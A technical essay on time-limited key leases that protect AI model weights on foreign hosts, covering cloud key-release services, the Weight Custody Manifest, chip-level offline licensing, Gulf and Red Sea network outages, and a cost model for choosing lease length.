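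Google Confidential Space issues tokens that last an hour. Suppose a site gets a token at midnight and uses it to obtain the weight key at 00:01. The token expires at 01:00, but the key still works the following week. Software in the virtual machine can get a new token before the old one expires, but this has no effect on the key, which has no expiry time.

Azure Secure Key Release works similarly. The developer stores a key in Microsoft's key vault with a policy attached. If the enclave presents an attestation token that satisfies the policy, the vault exports the key, encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt it. Azure's tokens typically last eight hours, while Trustee's last five minutes by default. The shorter lifetime leaves less time for the machine to change between passing the check and requesting the key, but it doesn't affect how long the enclave can use the key afterwards.

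Amazon's key service, AWS KMS, works with Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines inside Amazon's servers. The enclave attaches its signed attestation document directly to a decryption request, so it doesn't need a separate token. KMS decrypts the weight key with a master key that never leaves KMS, then returns the weight key encrypted for that enclave. If the developer later disables the master key, this blocks new decryption requests, but the enclave still has the weight key.

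The developer couldn't avoid this by having KMS decrypt the weights directly, because KMS is built to encrypt a few kilobytes at a time and a large model can take up a terabyte. A Nitro Enclave also has no GPU access, so it could manage a large model's keys but couldn't realistically run the model.

A developer could build a heartbeat on any of these services. For example, the enclave could ask the key service every two hours to decrypt a dummy value, over a connection that proves the service's identity, and count each success as a renewal. The developer would refuse a renewal by changing the access policy. The enclave's program would still have to keep time and enforce the expiry. If the cloud company is also the host, the developer would need a key service elsewhere.

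### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, created the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) for developers whose customers insist on running models on infrastructure the customers control, including "sovereign clouds" that keep everything within one country. The release consists of a preview specification, a Python toolkit and a public set of tests, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The specification hasn't reached version 1.0, so its requirements may change.

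Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and contains the policy for releasing their key. The policy lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence that a machine must provide. The builder, usually the developer, and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign it.

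The custodian's key broker must know in advance which manifest to accept. Otherwise, a host could write a lenient policy, sign it with two keys of its own and present it to the broker. The signatures would be valid, but the developer would never have approved the policy.

The signatures don't stop a dishonest custodian from ignoring the manifest and giving the key to anyone. The developer of a model hosted abroad should therefore act as custodian or choose one outside the host's country.

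WCM requires more than the other systems after the key arrives. The protected software must renew its authorization within a set period, which WCM calls the cadence, or stop serving and wipe the key. Each deployment's configuration sets the cadence. It is more like the lease length T than the renewal interval R, because missing the deadline ends the authorization.

Siddique leaves two important parts of the lease to the team that deploys the model. One is the connection to the serving loop, the code that receives requests and produces answers. This code has to check whether the authorization has lapsed.

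Periodic re-attestation also needs a suitable time source. If the software relied on the hypervisor's clock, the host could make a six-hour interval last as long as it wanted. A developer should therefore write the time source into the approved software and check it before releasing a key.

Siddique also cautions that a state transition in Python "alone cannot establish production memory zeroization", so the toolkit could record a lapse while copies of the key remained in memory. The requirement he describes covers only the held key, so the developer has to make sure the program clears the decrypted weights too.

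Siddique also points out that measurements identify the approved software but don't show that it is safe. If the approved serving program has a function that exports the weights, the machine will pass every check and still be able to export them.

### What the WCM tests cover

Siddique ran the toolkit's public example with version 0.28.2. The example created a manifest, signed it as both parties and made two key requests, each with a fresh challenge. The first request contained an approved measurement, and the broker released a placeholder key. The second contained a different measurement, as a request from a modified serving program would, and the broker refused it because the measurement wasn't on the approved list. The example used made-up attestation evidence and didn't load a model or start an enclave.

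The toolkit also passed all 91 of its conformance tests, which check that an implementation follows the specification. Help Net Security reports 32 tests at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. Siddique lists four areas: manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. If the levels follow the same order, 69 tests concern signatures and key release, and only 12 concern custody while the model runs.

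Siddique calls this a self-test of the reference toolkit, not independent certification. The tests check the processor evidence against root certificates created for testing instead of a manufacturer's real ones, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. They can therefore catch mistakes in the broker's rules, but they can't establish that an enclave on real hardware would protect the key or wipe it on time.

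The public example is even less informative about outages because it runs the broker and the workload in a single Python process, with no network traffic between them for a host to block or delay.

OPAQUE says it has also run the key-release exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. These runs are better evidence than a simulation, although the account is the company's own. But the exchange ends when the enclave receives the key, so even a successful run doesn't test what happens when a lease lapses.

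OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Matching builds help a developer confirm that the software it is approving is the software it reviewed, but they provide no evidence about wiping.

A test of the lapse itself would have to include a hostile host. On a version of the enclave whose memory the tester can inspect, it could go as follows:

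1. Load a real model onto the GPUs, cut the link, and confirm that the model stops answering when the lease runs out.
2. After the wipe, count the nonzero bytes in GPU memory and search the virtual machine's memory for copies of the key.
3. Repeat the test while the hypervisor slows the clock it supplies, and again while it pauses the virtual machine across the expiry time.
4. Let the broker refuse a renewal, drop the refusal on its way back, and confirm that the enclave still stops on time.
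5. Restart the machine from an old copy of its disk and confirm that it gets no extra time.

The third step matters most for a model hosted abroad, because a program that stops on time on a machine no one has tampered with may never detect that its clock is wrong.

Even a system that passed these tests would be vulnerable to a host that had extracted the hardware's signing key. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has taken it out. OPAQUE acknowledges that researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on these chips and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

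### A time limit in the chip

WCM relies on a program in the enclave to stop itself, and the host can pause that program. Offline licensing would instead put the time limit in the AI chip or its firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. The chip would work only with an up-to-date license, a signed file that someone could deliver without connecting the chip to the internet.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) considers offline licensing as a safeguard that might allow companies to export otherwise restricted chips. The aim is to control who can use powerful chips, so a regulator or manufacturer would issue the licenses. A model developer would need the issuer's cooperation to use the same mechanism for a key lease.

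James Petrie designed a version for existing chips in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024). It requires three security features:

- Firmware verification, so that the host can't install firmware that leaves out the license check.
- Rollback protection, so that the host can't return to genuine firmware from before the check existed.
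- Secure permanent memory, so that the chip can keep records that survive a restart.

Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 seemed to have all three features, and estimated that existing chips with them could support licensing within a year. Physical attacks could still defeat this version, though they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

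Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip to make physical attacks harder. Each block would check the license independently, so an attacker would have to defeat a very large number of checks. Each block would also use a random number to prevent the host from replaying an old license. Manufacturers could make the blocks from standard circuit components.

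A limit built into the chip could still work after the enclave's program fails. If the host pauses the virtual machine a minute before the lease expires, or an attacker takes over the serving program and removes its expiry check, the enclave can no longer enforce the lease. The GPU could still stop computing when its own license ran out, because it would have an independent timer, which enclave software lacks. A manufacturer could also design the GPU to wipe its memory at that point.

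But the license controls a chip, while a key lease is meant to control a model. A thief who has copied the weights can run them on chips that don't need a license. Letting a chip's license expire would also stop every other model on that chip, including the host's own. A host might accept that risk as a condition of buying the chip, but would have good reason to object if one model developer could shut down the whole chip.

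Petrie's two papers present designs for chip makers to build, so a developer who needs a lease now would have to start with enclave software.

| System | Check before release | Renewal | If a later check fails or the permission lapses | Who acts | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's reference architecture with Trustee | Processor, GPU, software and policy | Typically one check at startup | Broker refuses new requests; a failed check alone leaves the delivered key in place | Key broker | Published design and open-source software |
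| Corvex Secure Model Weights | Host's hardware and software | None announced | No action announced | Nobody named | Company's announcement of early availability |
| Azure Secure Key Release | Attestation token that meets the key's policy | New token for a new request | Vault refuses to release the key again; delivered key remains | Key vault | Commercial service for key release |
| Google Confidential Space | Attestation token that meets the access policy | Token refreshes; key has no expiry | Key service refuses new requests; delivered key remains | Key service | Commercial service for key release |
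| AWS KMS with Nitro Enclaves | Signed attestation document | New document for a new request | KMS refuses new requests; decrypted weight key remains | KMS | Commercial service for key release |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Approved measurements and hardware evidence | Required within the configured cadence | Stop serving and wipe the held key | Program in the enclave | 91 tests on synthetic evidence; OPAQUE's account of key release on real hardware |
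| Offline licensing | Valid license for the chip | New license from the issuer | Chip stops working | Chip or its firmware | Published designs |

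## What outages have looked like from the Gulf and the Red Sea

If a model needs regular key renewals to keep running, a network fault can shut it down. The Gulf is a good place to study that risk because the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are investing billions of dollars in AI and digital infrastructure, as Maccioni reports in *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (2026), and the region relies on cables through the Red Sea. Several of those cables failed together in February 2024 and again in September 2025, and repairs took up to six months. A site in Dubai with leased keys could probably still have renewed them throughout both events, because most traffic took other routes.

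### February 2024: a drifting ship

In mid-February 2024, missiles from Houthi-controlled Yemen hit the Rubymar, a cargo ship loaded with about 41,000 tons of fertilizer. The crew dropped an anchor and abandoned the ship, which drifted for about two weeks before sinking on March 2. On February 24, three internet cables in the area developed faults. The US government and an industry group both thought the dragging anchor was the likely cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Houthi-Sunk Ship Seen as Likely Cause of Severed Red Sea Cables* (2024). The Houthi-run telecommunications ministry denied involvement.

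In *What Caused the Red Sea Submarine Cable Cuts?*, Madory worked out the order of the failures from changes in internet routing. Networks in East Africa lost service at 09:46 UTC, which pointed to the Seacom cable. A second group of disruptions at 09:51 followed the path of AAE-1, which links Southeast Asia to Europe. The third cable, Europe India Gateway (EIG), had been out of service since a cut in December, so a second cut had little effect.

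Some reports counted four damaged cables. HGC (2024), a Hong Kong telecommunications company, listed Seacom, TGN, AAE-1 and EIG. But TeleGeography's *What We Know (And Don't) About Multiple Cable Faults* explains that Seacom and Tata TGN-Eurasia are two names for the same cable. So three cables were damaged, and only two of them had been carrying traffic that morning.

Estimates of the lost traffic differ even more. HGC put it at 25 percent. In 2025 the head of RETN, another network company, said the cuts had disrupted as much as 70 percent of the data flow between Europe and Asia, according to Capacity Media's *Ship likely cut subsea cables in the Red Sea*. Both companies have some interest in making other companies' routes sound fragile. TeleGeography, a research firm, counted 14 cables in the Red Sea, 11 of which were still available.

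The cuts did not disconnect any country from the internet, but service was noticeably worse in India, Pakistan and parts of East Africa, according to IEEE ComSoc's *HGC Global Communications, DE-CIX & Intelsat perspectives on damaged Red Sea internet cables*. Madory's routing data shows that Etisalat, an operator in the United Arab Emirates, lost its connections through the carriers Arelion and NTT on one of its routes at 09:51. Telecom Italia and Singtel replaced them, and Lumen took on more of the traffic.

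King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, a Saudi research institution, reached the rest of the internet only through Tata, and its route disappeared when Seacom failed. A site running on leased keys with a single carrier could have lost its heartbeats in the same way, even though Saudi Arabia as a whole stayed online.

Politics delayed the repairs. By May, Yemen's internationally recognized government had approved work on Seacom and EIG but refused a permit for AAE-1 because of a dispute with one of the cable's owners, according to TechCentral (2024). The Houthis, who controlled much of the coast, required their own permits. *Damaged Subsea Cables Repaired in Red Sea* (Solon and Hatem, 2024) reports that AAE-1 was nevertheless repaired first, in mid-July. The same ship, the Niwa, later repaired the other two, according to DCD. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) puts the total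 repair time at six months.

Those months were expensive for Seacom, whose contribution to its majority shareholder's headline earnings fell by about 78 percent that financial year, according to TechCentral. But the company had rerouted traffic up the west coast of Africa, and CIO Africa's *SEACOM Subsea Cable completes marine fault repair* carried its statement that its managed network services "were not severely impacted". The repair time is therefore a poor guide to how long a customer was cut off.

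### September 2025: a slower internet

The next large failure began on the evening of September 5, 2025. Kentik (2025), a network-monitoring company, saw most of the disruptions start just after 22:30 UTC. Microsoft told customers of its Azure cloud service that the disruption started at 05:45 the next morning. One network in Yemen had lost a connection as early as 15:13 on September 5. Several cables failed, so there may be no single correct starting time.

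The first public reports named two cables, SMW4 and IMEWE, which connect South Asia with Europe through the Middle East. TRT World reported that the monitoring group NetBlocks placed those faults near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. *Fears of cable cuts in Red Sea, internet disruptions rise* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, later listed FALCON GCX and EIG as well. The early reports were incomplete, so the higher count does not mean that two more cables failed later.

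Industry specialists blamed a commercial ship's anchor but disagreed with NetBlocks about where the damage occurred. Capacity Media reported it in the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, more than 1,000 kilometers south of Jeddah. The measurements Hicks described in *Diving Into the Red Sea Cable Cuts & More Outage News* fit the Jeddah account better. Traffic from Riyadh lost packets on its way abroad, and that traffic usually reaches the undersea cables through Jeddah.

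Azure got most of the early attention because Microsoft had announced the problem. Its notice warned of longer network delays on routes through the Middle East. Barton reports in *Microsoft Says Azure Service Fine After Red Sea Cables Cut* (2025) that Microsoft was no longer detecting problems with Azure by the end of September 6. Microsoft had rerouted traffic around the damaged cables and expected some delays to last until the repairs were complete, according to a copy of its notice on IsDown (2025).

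Kentik's measurements suggested that Azure was one of the less affected clouds. Connections between Amazon's data centers in Mumbai and Frankfurt were slower for days, and Google's site in Doha had longer delays to the rest of the Gulf, Europe and South Asia. Etisalat and du, the two main operators in the United Arab Emirates, each lost two international carriers but kept others. YemenNet fell back on a satellite link.

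Hicks distinguishes between long international routes and those near the damage. Traffic between Amazon's cloud and Europe took an extra 100 to 200 milliseconds but lost almost no packets. Routes through Jeddah had both delays and losses. The routes near the damage are the greater concern for a lease lasting several hours, because heavy packet loss can make a connection fail, whereas an extra 200 milliseconds hardly matters.

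Capacity Media reported in September that repairs would take several days or weeks. Repairs to three of the cables took five months, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026, according to Mauldin. A developer who relied on the first estimate would have badly underestimated the repair time, but probably not how long the heartbeat would be interrupted.

### How much traffic a heartbeat needs

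An AMD SEV-SNP attestation report is 1,184 bytes. Its supporting certificates add several kilobytes, and each GPU supplies its own report and certificates. If each report with its certificates takes 10 kilobytes, a server with one confidential virtual machine and eight GPUs sends 90 kilobytes, and other messages bring the heartbeat to about 100 kilobytes.

The average traffic for a whole site is

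traffic = 8·N·s ÷ R

where N is the number of servers, s the size of a heartbeat in bytes, R the renewal interval in seconds, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. For a very large site with 5,000 servers that renew hourly,

8 × 5,000 × 100,000 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 1.1 million bits per second

That is 1.1 Mbit/s for 40,000 GPUs, less than an ordinary video stream. Renewing every two hours would halve it. If the heartbeat were five times its estimated size, the site would still need only 5.6 Mbit/s.

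A satellite link of 10 Mbit/s could therefore carry the heartbeats, provided the servers didn't all send their evidence at once. If they did, the site would have 500 megabytes to send, which would take 6 minutes and 40 seconds. If the home key service accepted evidence only within a minute of sending its nonce, most of the servers would miss the deadline and would probably retry together. The servers should spread their heartbeats across the hour and wait a random time before retrying.

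Delay is less of a problem. The National's *Fears of Middle East internet cuts over Iranian threat to undersea cables* (2026) gives the distance to a satellite as 35,784 kilometers. A message and its reply must each travel up and down, which takes about 0.48 seconds in total at the speed of light. If a heartbeat needs four such exchanges, two to open an encrypted connection and two for the nonce and the evidence, the satellite adds about two seconds. The longer routes of September 2025 would have added less than one second.

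A congested link also drops packets. A 100-kilobyte heartbeat fills about 70 packets, so a 5 percent loss would mean resending three or four. The heartbeat would usually still finish within seconds, but at much higher loss rates the connection might time out and the enclave would have to try again. If the host allowed it, the operator could give heartbeats priority over customers' traffic.

The same satellite link would be hopeless for delivering the model, because a terabyte at 10 Mbit/s takes more than nine days.

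### When nothing gets through

Some failures block even a small message, and governments cause several of these deliberately. Iraq has repeatedly turned off the internet for a few hours at a time to prevent cheating in school exams. In September 2025 the Taliban disconnected Afghanistan for about two days, and in November 2019 Iran cut off nearly all foreign traffic for about a week.

Many services inside Iran kept working during the 2019 internet shutdown. A model running there on a leased key could have kept answering local customers while its heartbeats failed to reach the developer, until the lease expired. The developer would have had trouble telling why the heartbeats had stopped, because a government can order a shutdown before seizing a data center, but governments also order shutdowns during exams and protests.

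Censorship equipment can block one type of connection without affecting others. On August 19, 2025, connections from China to foreign servers on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, failed for 74 minutes. Hicks found that ports 22, 80 and 8443 still worked. Most software would send a heartbeat over port 443, so an enclave in China would have failed to renew its lease even though the network was otherwise working.

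Routing and domain name system (DNS) failures can make the home key service unreachable even when every cable is intact. Routers exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and DNS translates names into those addresses. In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another. Its DNS servers then withdrew the routes to themselves, and nobody could reach Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp for about six hours.

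Local network faults are more common and usually shorter. In September 2025, damage to fiber in Bulgaria left Google with too little capacity in the region, and people in Turkey, Greece and Bulgaria had trouble using its services for about an hour. Automatic rerouting wasn't enough, so engineers moved the traffic by hand. ThousandEyes, the monitoring service that Hicks writes for, counted 1,117 network outages worldwide in August 2025, up from 767 in July, though few of them would have affected any particular site.

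The home key service can also fail, and then no site can renew. If it runs in a commercial cloud, it depends on that cloud's database, network and access controls. Three large failures in 2025 affected different parts of that list, and the providers published reports on each:

- On June 12, a faulty policy update crashed the Google Cloud program that checks whether requests are allowed. The update had spread worldwide within seconds, so spreading a key service across Google's regions would not have helped. Most regions recovered in about two hours and the slowest in about three, although some products took longer.
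- On October 20, Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost the DNS record for its DynamoDB database in Virginia, because two automated processes had interfered with each other. The database failed for almost three hours. Problems with new virtual servers and load balancers continued, and the whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours.
- On October 29, Microsoft made a faulty change to Azure Front Door, the network that connects users to many services on Azure. The disruption lasted more than eight hours.

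These figures cover whole incidents, and a key service might have been down for much less time. A service that kept its lease records outside DynamoDB and ran on existing servers could have stayed up through much of the AWS failure. But if customers' enclaves reached the service through Azure Front Door, it could have been down long enough for every six-hour lease to lapse, even at sites with perfect network connections.

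The three providers also fixed their faults within hours, while cable repairs can take months. Engineers can reverse a bad configuration remotely once they find it, but a cable repair needs a ship, a permit and safe water. However, operators can often reroute a cable's traffic within minutes, whereas a key service with no second location stays down until the fault is fixed.

### The war of 2026

Iran's war with the United States and Israel has damaged data centers more than cables. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby, according to Fortune (2026). AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

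AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers meant to back one another up. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the AWS region in the Emirates, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The third kept running, but some of its services depended on the damaged zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that standard recovery plans assume a local fire or power failure, and did not work when two zones were lost together.

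AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Later in March, more drone activity disrupted AWS service in Bahrain, and the company again asked customers in the affected regions to move their work elsewhere, according to The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

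A server that has lost power needs a new lease when it restarts. If the model has to move to another country, the developer must first approve the chips there. The developer might also not want to renew leases at a damaged site until it knows who has been inside.

Undersea cables had fared better as of late April, when Maccioni wrote that they had been spared but that a damaged ship could still drag an anchor across them. Repair was a bigger worry. According to Mauldin, only one of the five ships owned by e-Marine, the company that repairs the Gulf's cables, was in the Gulf in March. If ships could not pass through the Strait of Hormuz, every repair there would depend on that one.

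In May, the maritime data company Windward reported that Alcatel Submarine Networks, a major cable installer, had paused repairs in the Gulf. Iran had demanded permits and "protection fees" for cables in its waters, according to Iran International's *Alcatel pauses subsea cable repairs in Persian Gulf as Iran plans fees* (2026). Alcatel had not responded when The National asked about the pause, so the claim that repairs were paused relies on Windward's account.

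The lack of repairs uses up the spare routes. The September 2025 cuts did not damage SMW5, but by April 2026 it was running degraded, with electrical faults in the Red Sea that repair ships could not safely reach. AAE-1 was congested and another cable, TGN-Gulf, was full, according to The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026). After a further cut, traffic would have less spare capacity to fall back on than in 2025.

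In October, two senior Iranian security officials told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to cut the Gulf's cables if the United States and Israel attacked again. Hindustan Times' *Iran's threat to Gulf undersea cables* reports that one of them said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. Also in October, three sanctioned tankers and an Iranian fishing vessel slowed and circled near cable routes, and some turned off their tracking signals, according to UA.News' *Windward tracked Iran-linked tankers near subsea cables*. In November, UKNIP's *Iran Threatens Undersea Internet Cables in Strait of Hormuz* reported that there was no confirmed evidence that the ships had tried to damage anything.

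Accounts differ on what an attack would do. UA.News states that Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on cables through the strait. Mauldin, who studies these networks for TeleGeography, lists land connections from Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar to Saudi Arabia, and another from Kuwait to Iraq. His account is more convincing because he names the routes, but he warns that they may be too small to carry all the traffic. They would have room for a megabit per second of heartbeats. A lease would still be at risk if the same war damaged the land routes or if customers' traffic crowded out the heartbeats.

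Places with fewer cable routes have less protection against outages. Taiwan's Matsu Islands rely on two undersea cables to the main island, and those cables were cut 27 times between 2018 and 2022, according to CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership*. A developer choosing a site should look at the number of independent routes before the number of cable faults.

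The table covers the main types of outage. Its longest durations come only from the cases described here, so longer outages may have happened elsewhere.

| Type of outage | Frequency | Typical duration | Longest case here | Would a heartbeat have got through? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts to some of the cables on a busy route | 150 to 200 cable faults a year worldwide | Weeks to repair; often minutes to reroute | Six months for the 2024 repairs; one cable cut in September 2025 still out in March 2026 | Usually, with a short delay |
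| Loss of a site's only carrier | Unknown | Until the carrier reroutes or the site finds another | Unknown | No |
| National shutdown | Varies by country | Hours to days | About a week, Iran in 2019 | No, unless the site had a link outside the government's control |
| Blocking of one port | Unknown | Unknown | 74 minutes, China in 2025 | Only on another port |
| Routing or name-service failure | Large ones are rare | Up to several hours | About six hours, Facebook in 2021 | No, if it affected the home key service |
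| Failure of the key service's cloud | Three large failures in 2025 | Three to eight hours | About 14 and a half hours, AWS in October 2025 | Only if the key service avoided the failed parts or had a second location |
| War damage to the data center | Two disruptions at AWS in Bahrain and one in the Emirates in March 2026 | Unknown; AWS expected a long recovery | Unknown | No, while the servers had no power |

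## Choosing the lease length

A longer lease keeps a site running through more outages, but it also gives anyone who seizes the site more time with a working model. A developer can weigh these two effects but will have to guess some of the numbers.

### Tolerance and exposure

With lease length T and renewal interval R, an outage can begin at any point between two heartbeats, so it finds

T − R ≤ time left ≤ T

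An outage longer than T always causes a lapse, and one shorter than T − R never does if the enclave renews promptly. If outages start at random moments, one of length D between those limits causes a lapse with probability

(D − (T − R)) ÷ R

At the hypothetical site with a six-hour lease and a two-hour renewal interval, a five-hour outage has a (5 − 4) ÷ 2, or 50 percent, chance of causing a lapse.

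A host that seizes the model and cuts the link gets the same remaining time, plus the grace period g. Because the host can see heartbeats cross its network, it can cut the link just after one. The developer should therefore assume the worst case of T + g, which is six and a half hours at this site.

Any content filters, usage limits and customer logins in the serving program still work until the lease runs out, though they may not help much if the host has its own customer account. At 50,000 tokens a second, the site could produce about a billion tokens before then.

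Shortening R lets the site tolerate longer outages without increasing the exposure. If the site renewed every ten minutes, it would survive any outage of up to 5 hours 50 minutes instead of four hours, and a hostile host would still get six and a half hours. Or the developer could cut T to 4 hours 10 minutes and keep the four-hour guarantee. The heartbeats from 5,000 servers renewing every ten minutes would need only about 6.7 Mbit/s, so R should be as short as the network and the home key service can comfortably handle.

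When Gray and Cheriton chose ten seconds for their file leases, they assumed that failures were too rare to affect the average response time. But failures determine how long a lease for model weights should be.

### Seizures that nobody notices

A host that wants to keep the model for longer can leave the link alone. The hardware and software haven't changed, so the heartbeats keep passing and the home key service keeps renewing the lease. The exposure is then at most

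δ + T + g

where δ is the time between the seizure and the developer's first refusal. A short lease starts to help only once the home key service refuses.

Suppose a developer cuts its lease from 24 hours to six. Ignoring the grace period, if it learns of a seizure within an hour, the maximum exposure falls from 25 hours to seven. If it takes ten days to find out, the maximum falls from 264 hours to 246, or only 7 percent. In that case, the developer would gain more from inspections or an alarm that the host can't silence.

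Stolen laptops present the same problem. *Keypad*, by Geambasu, John and colleagues, describes a file system that encrypts each file with its own key and stores the keys on a remote server. The laptop fetches a key when it needs one and erases it after 100 seconds unless the file is still in use. In the paper's example, a businesswoman returns from a two-hour dinner to find her laptop missing. The server stops releasing keys once she reports the loss, but the thief has already had two hours to request them, so reducing the key lifetime from 100 seconds to ten would make almost no difference.

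Keypad's main protection during those two hours is the server's log of every key request, which lets the owner find out which files the thief might have opened. Geambasu and colleagues also count a file as exposed if the laptop fetched its key in the 100 seconds before the loss, because the thief could have copied that key from memory.

A lease has no equivalent record. Heartbeats show the developer that the enclave is running, but not who is using it. The developer could include in each heartbeat the number of tokens the model has processed, which might reveal a sudden change in use. However, a patient thief could keep usage within the normal range.

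### The cost of one more hour

A simple formula can balance the two risks. The expected yearly cost of a lease of length T is

s·v·T + L·c·E[max(D − T, 0)]

The terms are:

- s, the expected number of seizures a year.
- v, the harm from each hour that a hostile host has a working model.
- L, the number of outages a year.
- c, the cost of each hour that the model is down.
- D, the length of an outage, which varies from one to the next.
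- E[max(D − T, 0)], the average time for which an outage continues after the lease has run out. An outage shorter than T counts as zero.

The formula omits the detection delay and the grace period because they add the same amount, s·v·(δ + g), whatever the lease length. It also assumes that R is very short, so that the full lease remains when any outage begins.

Lengthening the lease by an hour adds about s·v to the expected yearly harm. It saves an hour of downtime only in outages that are still going on when the lease expires, which is worth about L·c·P(D > T), where P(D > T) is the probability that an outage lasts longer than T. The total cost is lowest when these amounts are equal:

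P(D > T) = s·v ÷ (L·c)

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, every extra minute of lease does more harm than good, so the developer should use the shortest lease the heartbeats allow.

To illustrate, suppose the chance of a seizure is 1 percent a year and each hour of misuse does $1 million of harm. The site has six outages a year, and an hour of downtime costs $50,000. All four figures are invented. They give

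(0.01 × 1,000,000) ÷ (6 × 50,000) = 1/30

so the lease should be long enough that only one outage in 30 outlasts it. At six outages a year, that is one lapse every five years.

The same result follows from estimating how likely it is that a silent site has merely had a fault. With six outages and a 1 percent chance of a seizure a year, the odds that a new silence is an ordinary fault are 600 to 1. Those odds fall as the silence continues, because engineers repair faults, while a host that has stolen a model has no reason to restore the link. Once the silence has lasted longer than all but one in 30 faults, the odds are down to 20 to 1. An hour of misuse does 20 times as much damage as an hour of downtime, so keeping the model running is no longer worthwhile at that point.

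### The same average, different leases

To turn the probability into a number of hours, the developer has to know how outage lengths vary. An average isn't enough, because outages at two sites can both average two hours but vary in length by different amounts.

At one site, outage lengths follow an exponential distribution:

P(D > T) = e^(−T/2)

Here, engineers can expect an outage to last another two hours, no matter how long it has already lasted.

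The other site's outages follow a Lomax distribution with shape 2 and scale 2 hours:

P(D > T) = (1 + T/2)^(−2)

This distribution has a heavy tail, so very long outages are rare but not negligible. The longer an outage has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. An outage that has lasted 10 hours is expected to last another 12.

Setting each probability to 1/30 gives

exponential: T = 2·ln 30 ≈ 6.8 hours

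Lomax: T = 2·(√30 − 1) ≈ 9.0 hours

If the site hosts a less dangerous model, whose misuse does $30,000 of harm an hour, the ratio falls to 1/1000 and the two answers differ widely.

| | Exponential | Lomax |
|---|---|---|
| Average outage | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Median outage | 1.4 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Outages longer than 6 hours | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Outages longer than 24 hours | 1 in 163,000 | 1 in 169 |
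| Best lease at a ratio of 1/30 | 6.8 hours | 9.0 hours |
| Best lease at a ratio of 1/1000 | 13.8 hours | 61.2 hours |

A wrong guess about the tail matters little at a ratio of 1/30 but more than doubles the expected cost at 1/1000. If the outages actually followed a Lomax distribution, choosing 6.8 hours at 1/30 would raise the developer's expected cost from about $199,000 to $204,000 a year. Choosing 13.8 hours at 1/1000 would raise it from about $37,000 to $80,000.

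The site's own records are unlikely to show which distribution is right. In ten years the site would have about 60 outages, of which about three would last longer than six hours under the exponential distribution and about four under the Lomax. Even under the Lomax, an outage longer than a day would happen only once every 28 years on average. The developer therefore has to look at rare events elsewhere. Iran's government cut off foreign traffic for a week in 2019. An outage that long would be practically impossible under an exponential distribution with a two-hour average, so that distribution is a poor choice for any country whose government might do the same.

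Long outages may also have different causes from short ones. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a service that Google's programs use to agree on things such as which server is in charge. A sample of Chubby installations had 61 outages in 700 days of combined operation, and 52 of them lasted less than 30 seconds. Network maintenance or suspected network faults caused six of the other nine. A developer could estimate brief faults from a site's records and treat cable cuts, shutdowns and failures of the home key service separately.

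The records should come from the site, because a key service can be running when the site can't reach it. Burrows found that Google's developers often missed this distinction. Chubby's worldwide installation was almost always up, but a program could usually reach a local installation more reliably.

Errors in estimating the chance of a seizure also matter more when the tail is heavy. A developer is unlikely to know that chance to within a factor of ten. If it were really 0.1 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the best lease would rise from 6.8 to 11.4 hours under the exponential distribution, but from 9 to almost 33 hours under the Lomax.

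The assumption about R has a smaller effect. If heartbeats occur every two hours, a six-hour lease has an average of five hours left when an outage begins, and the best lease at a ratio of 1/30 is about an hour longer under either distribution.

### Adding the cost of a restart

A lapse has a cost even if the link returns a minute later, because the enclave has to attest again and reload the model. If each lapse costs a fixed amount K, the yearly cost rises by L·K·P(D > T), and the best lease satisfies

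L·c·P(D > T) + L·K·f(T) = s·v

where f(T) is the probability density of outages at length T, or roughly the share of outages that end within an hour of expiry. A slightly longer lease saves the whole restart cost for the outages that would have ended just after it ran out.

| Restart cost | Best lease, exponential | Best lease, Lomax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 hours | 9.0 hours |
| $50,000, or one hour of downtime | 7.6 hours | 9.8 hours |
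| $225,000, or four and a half hours of downtime | 9.2 hours | 12.0 hours |

These lease lengths assume a ratio of 1/30. The longest restart time is about right for a site where 20 servers must reload through one slow storage link.

Restarts can be much more disruptive than the fault that causes them. Burrows describes a system of hundreds of machines that began a recovery lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby replaced its main server, which usually takes a few seconds. He estimates that this made failures last a hundred times as long and affect a hundred times as many machines.

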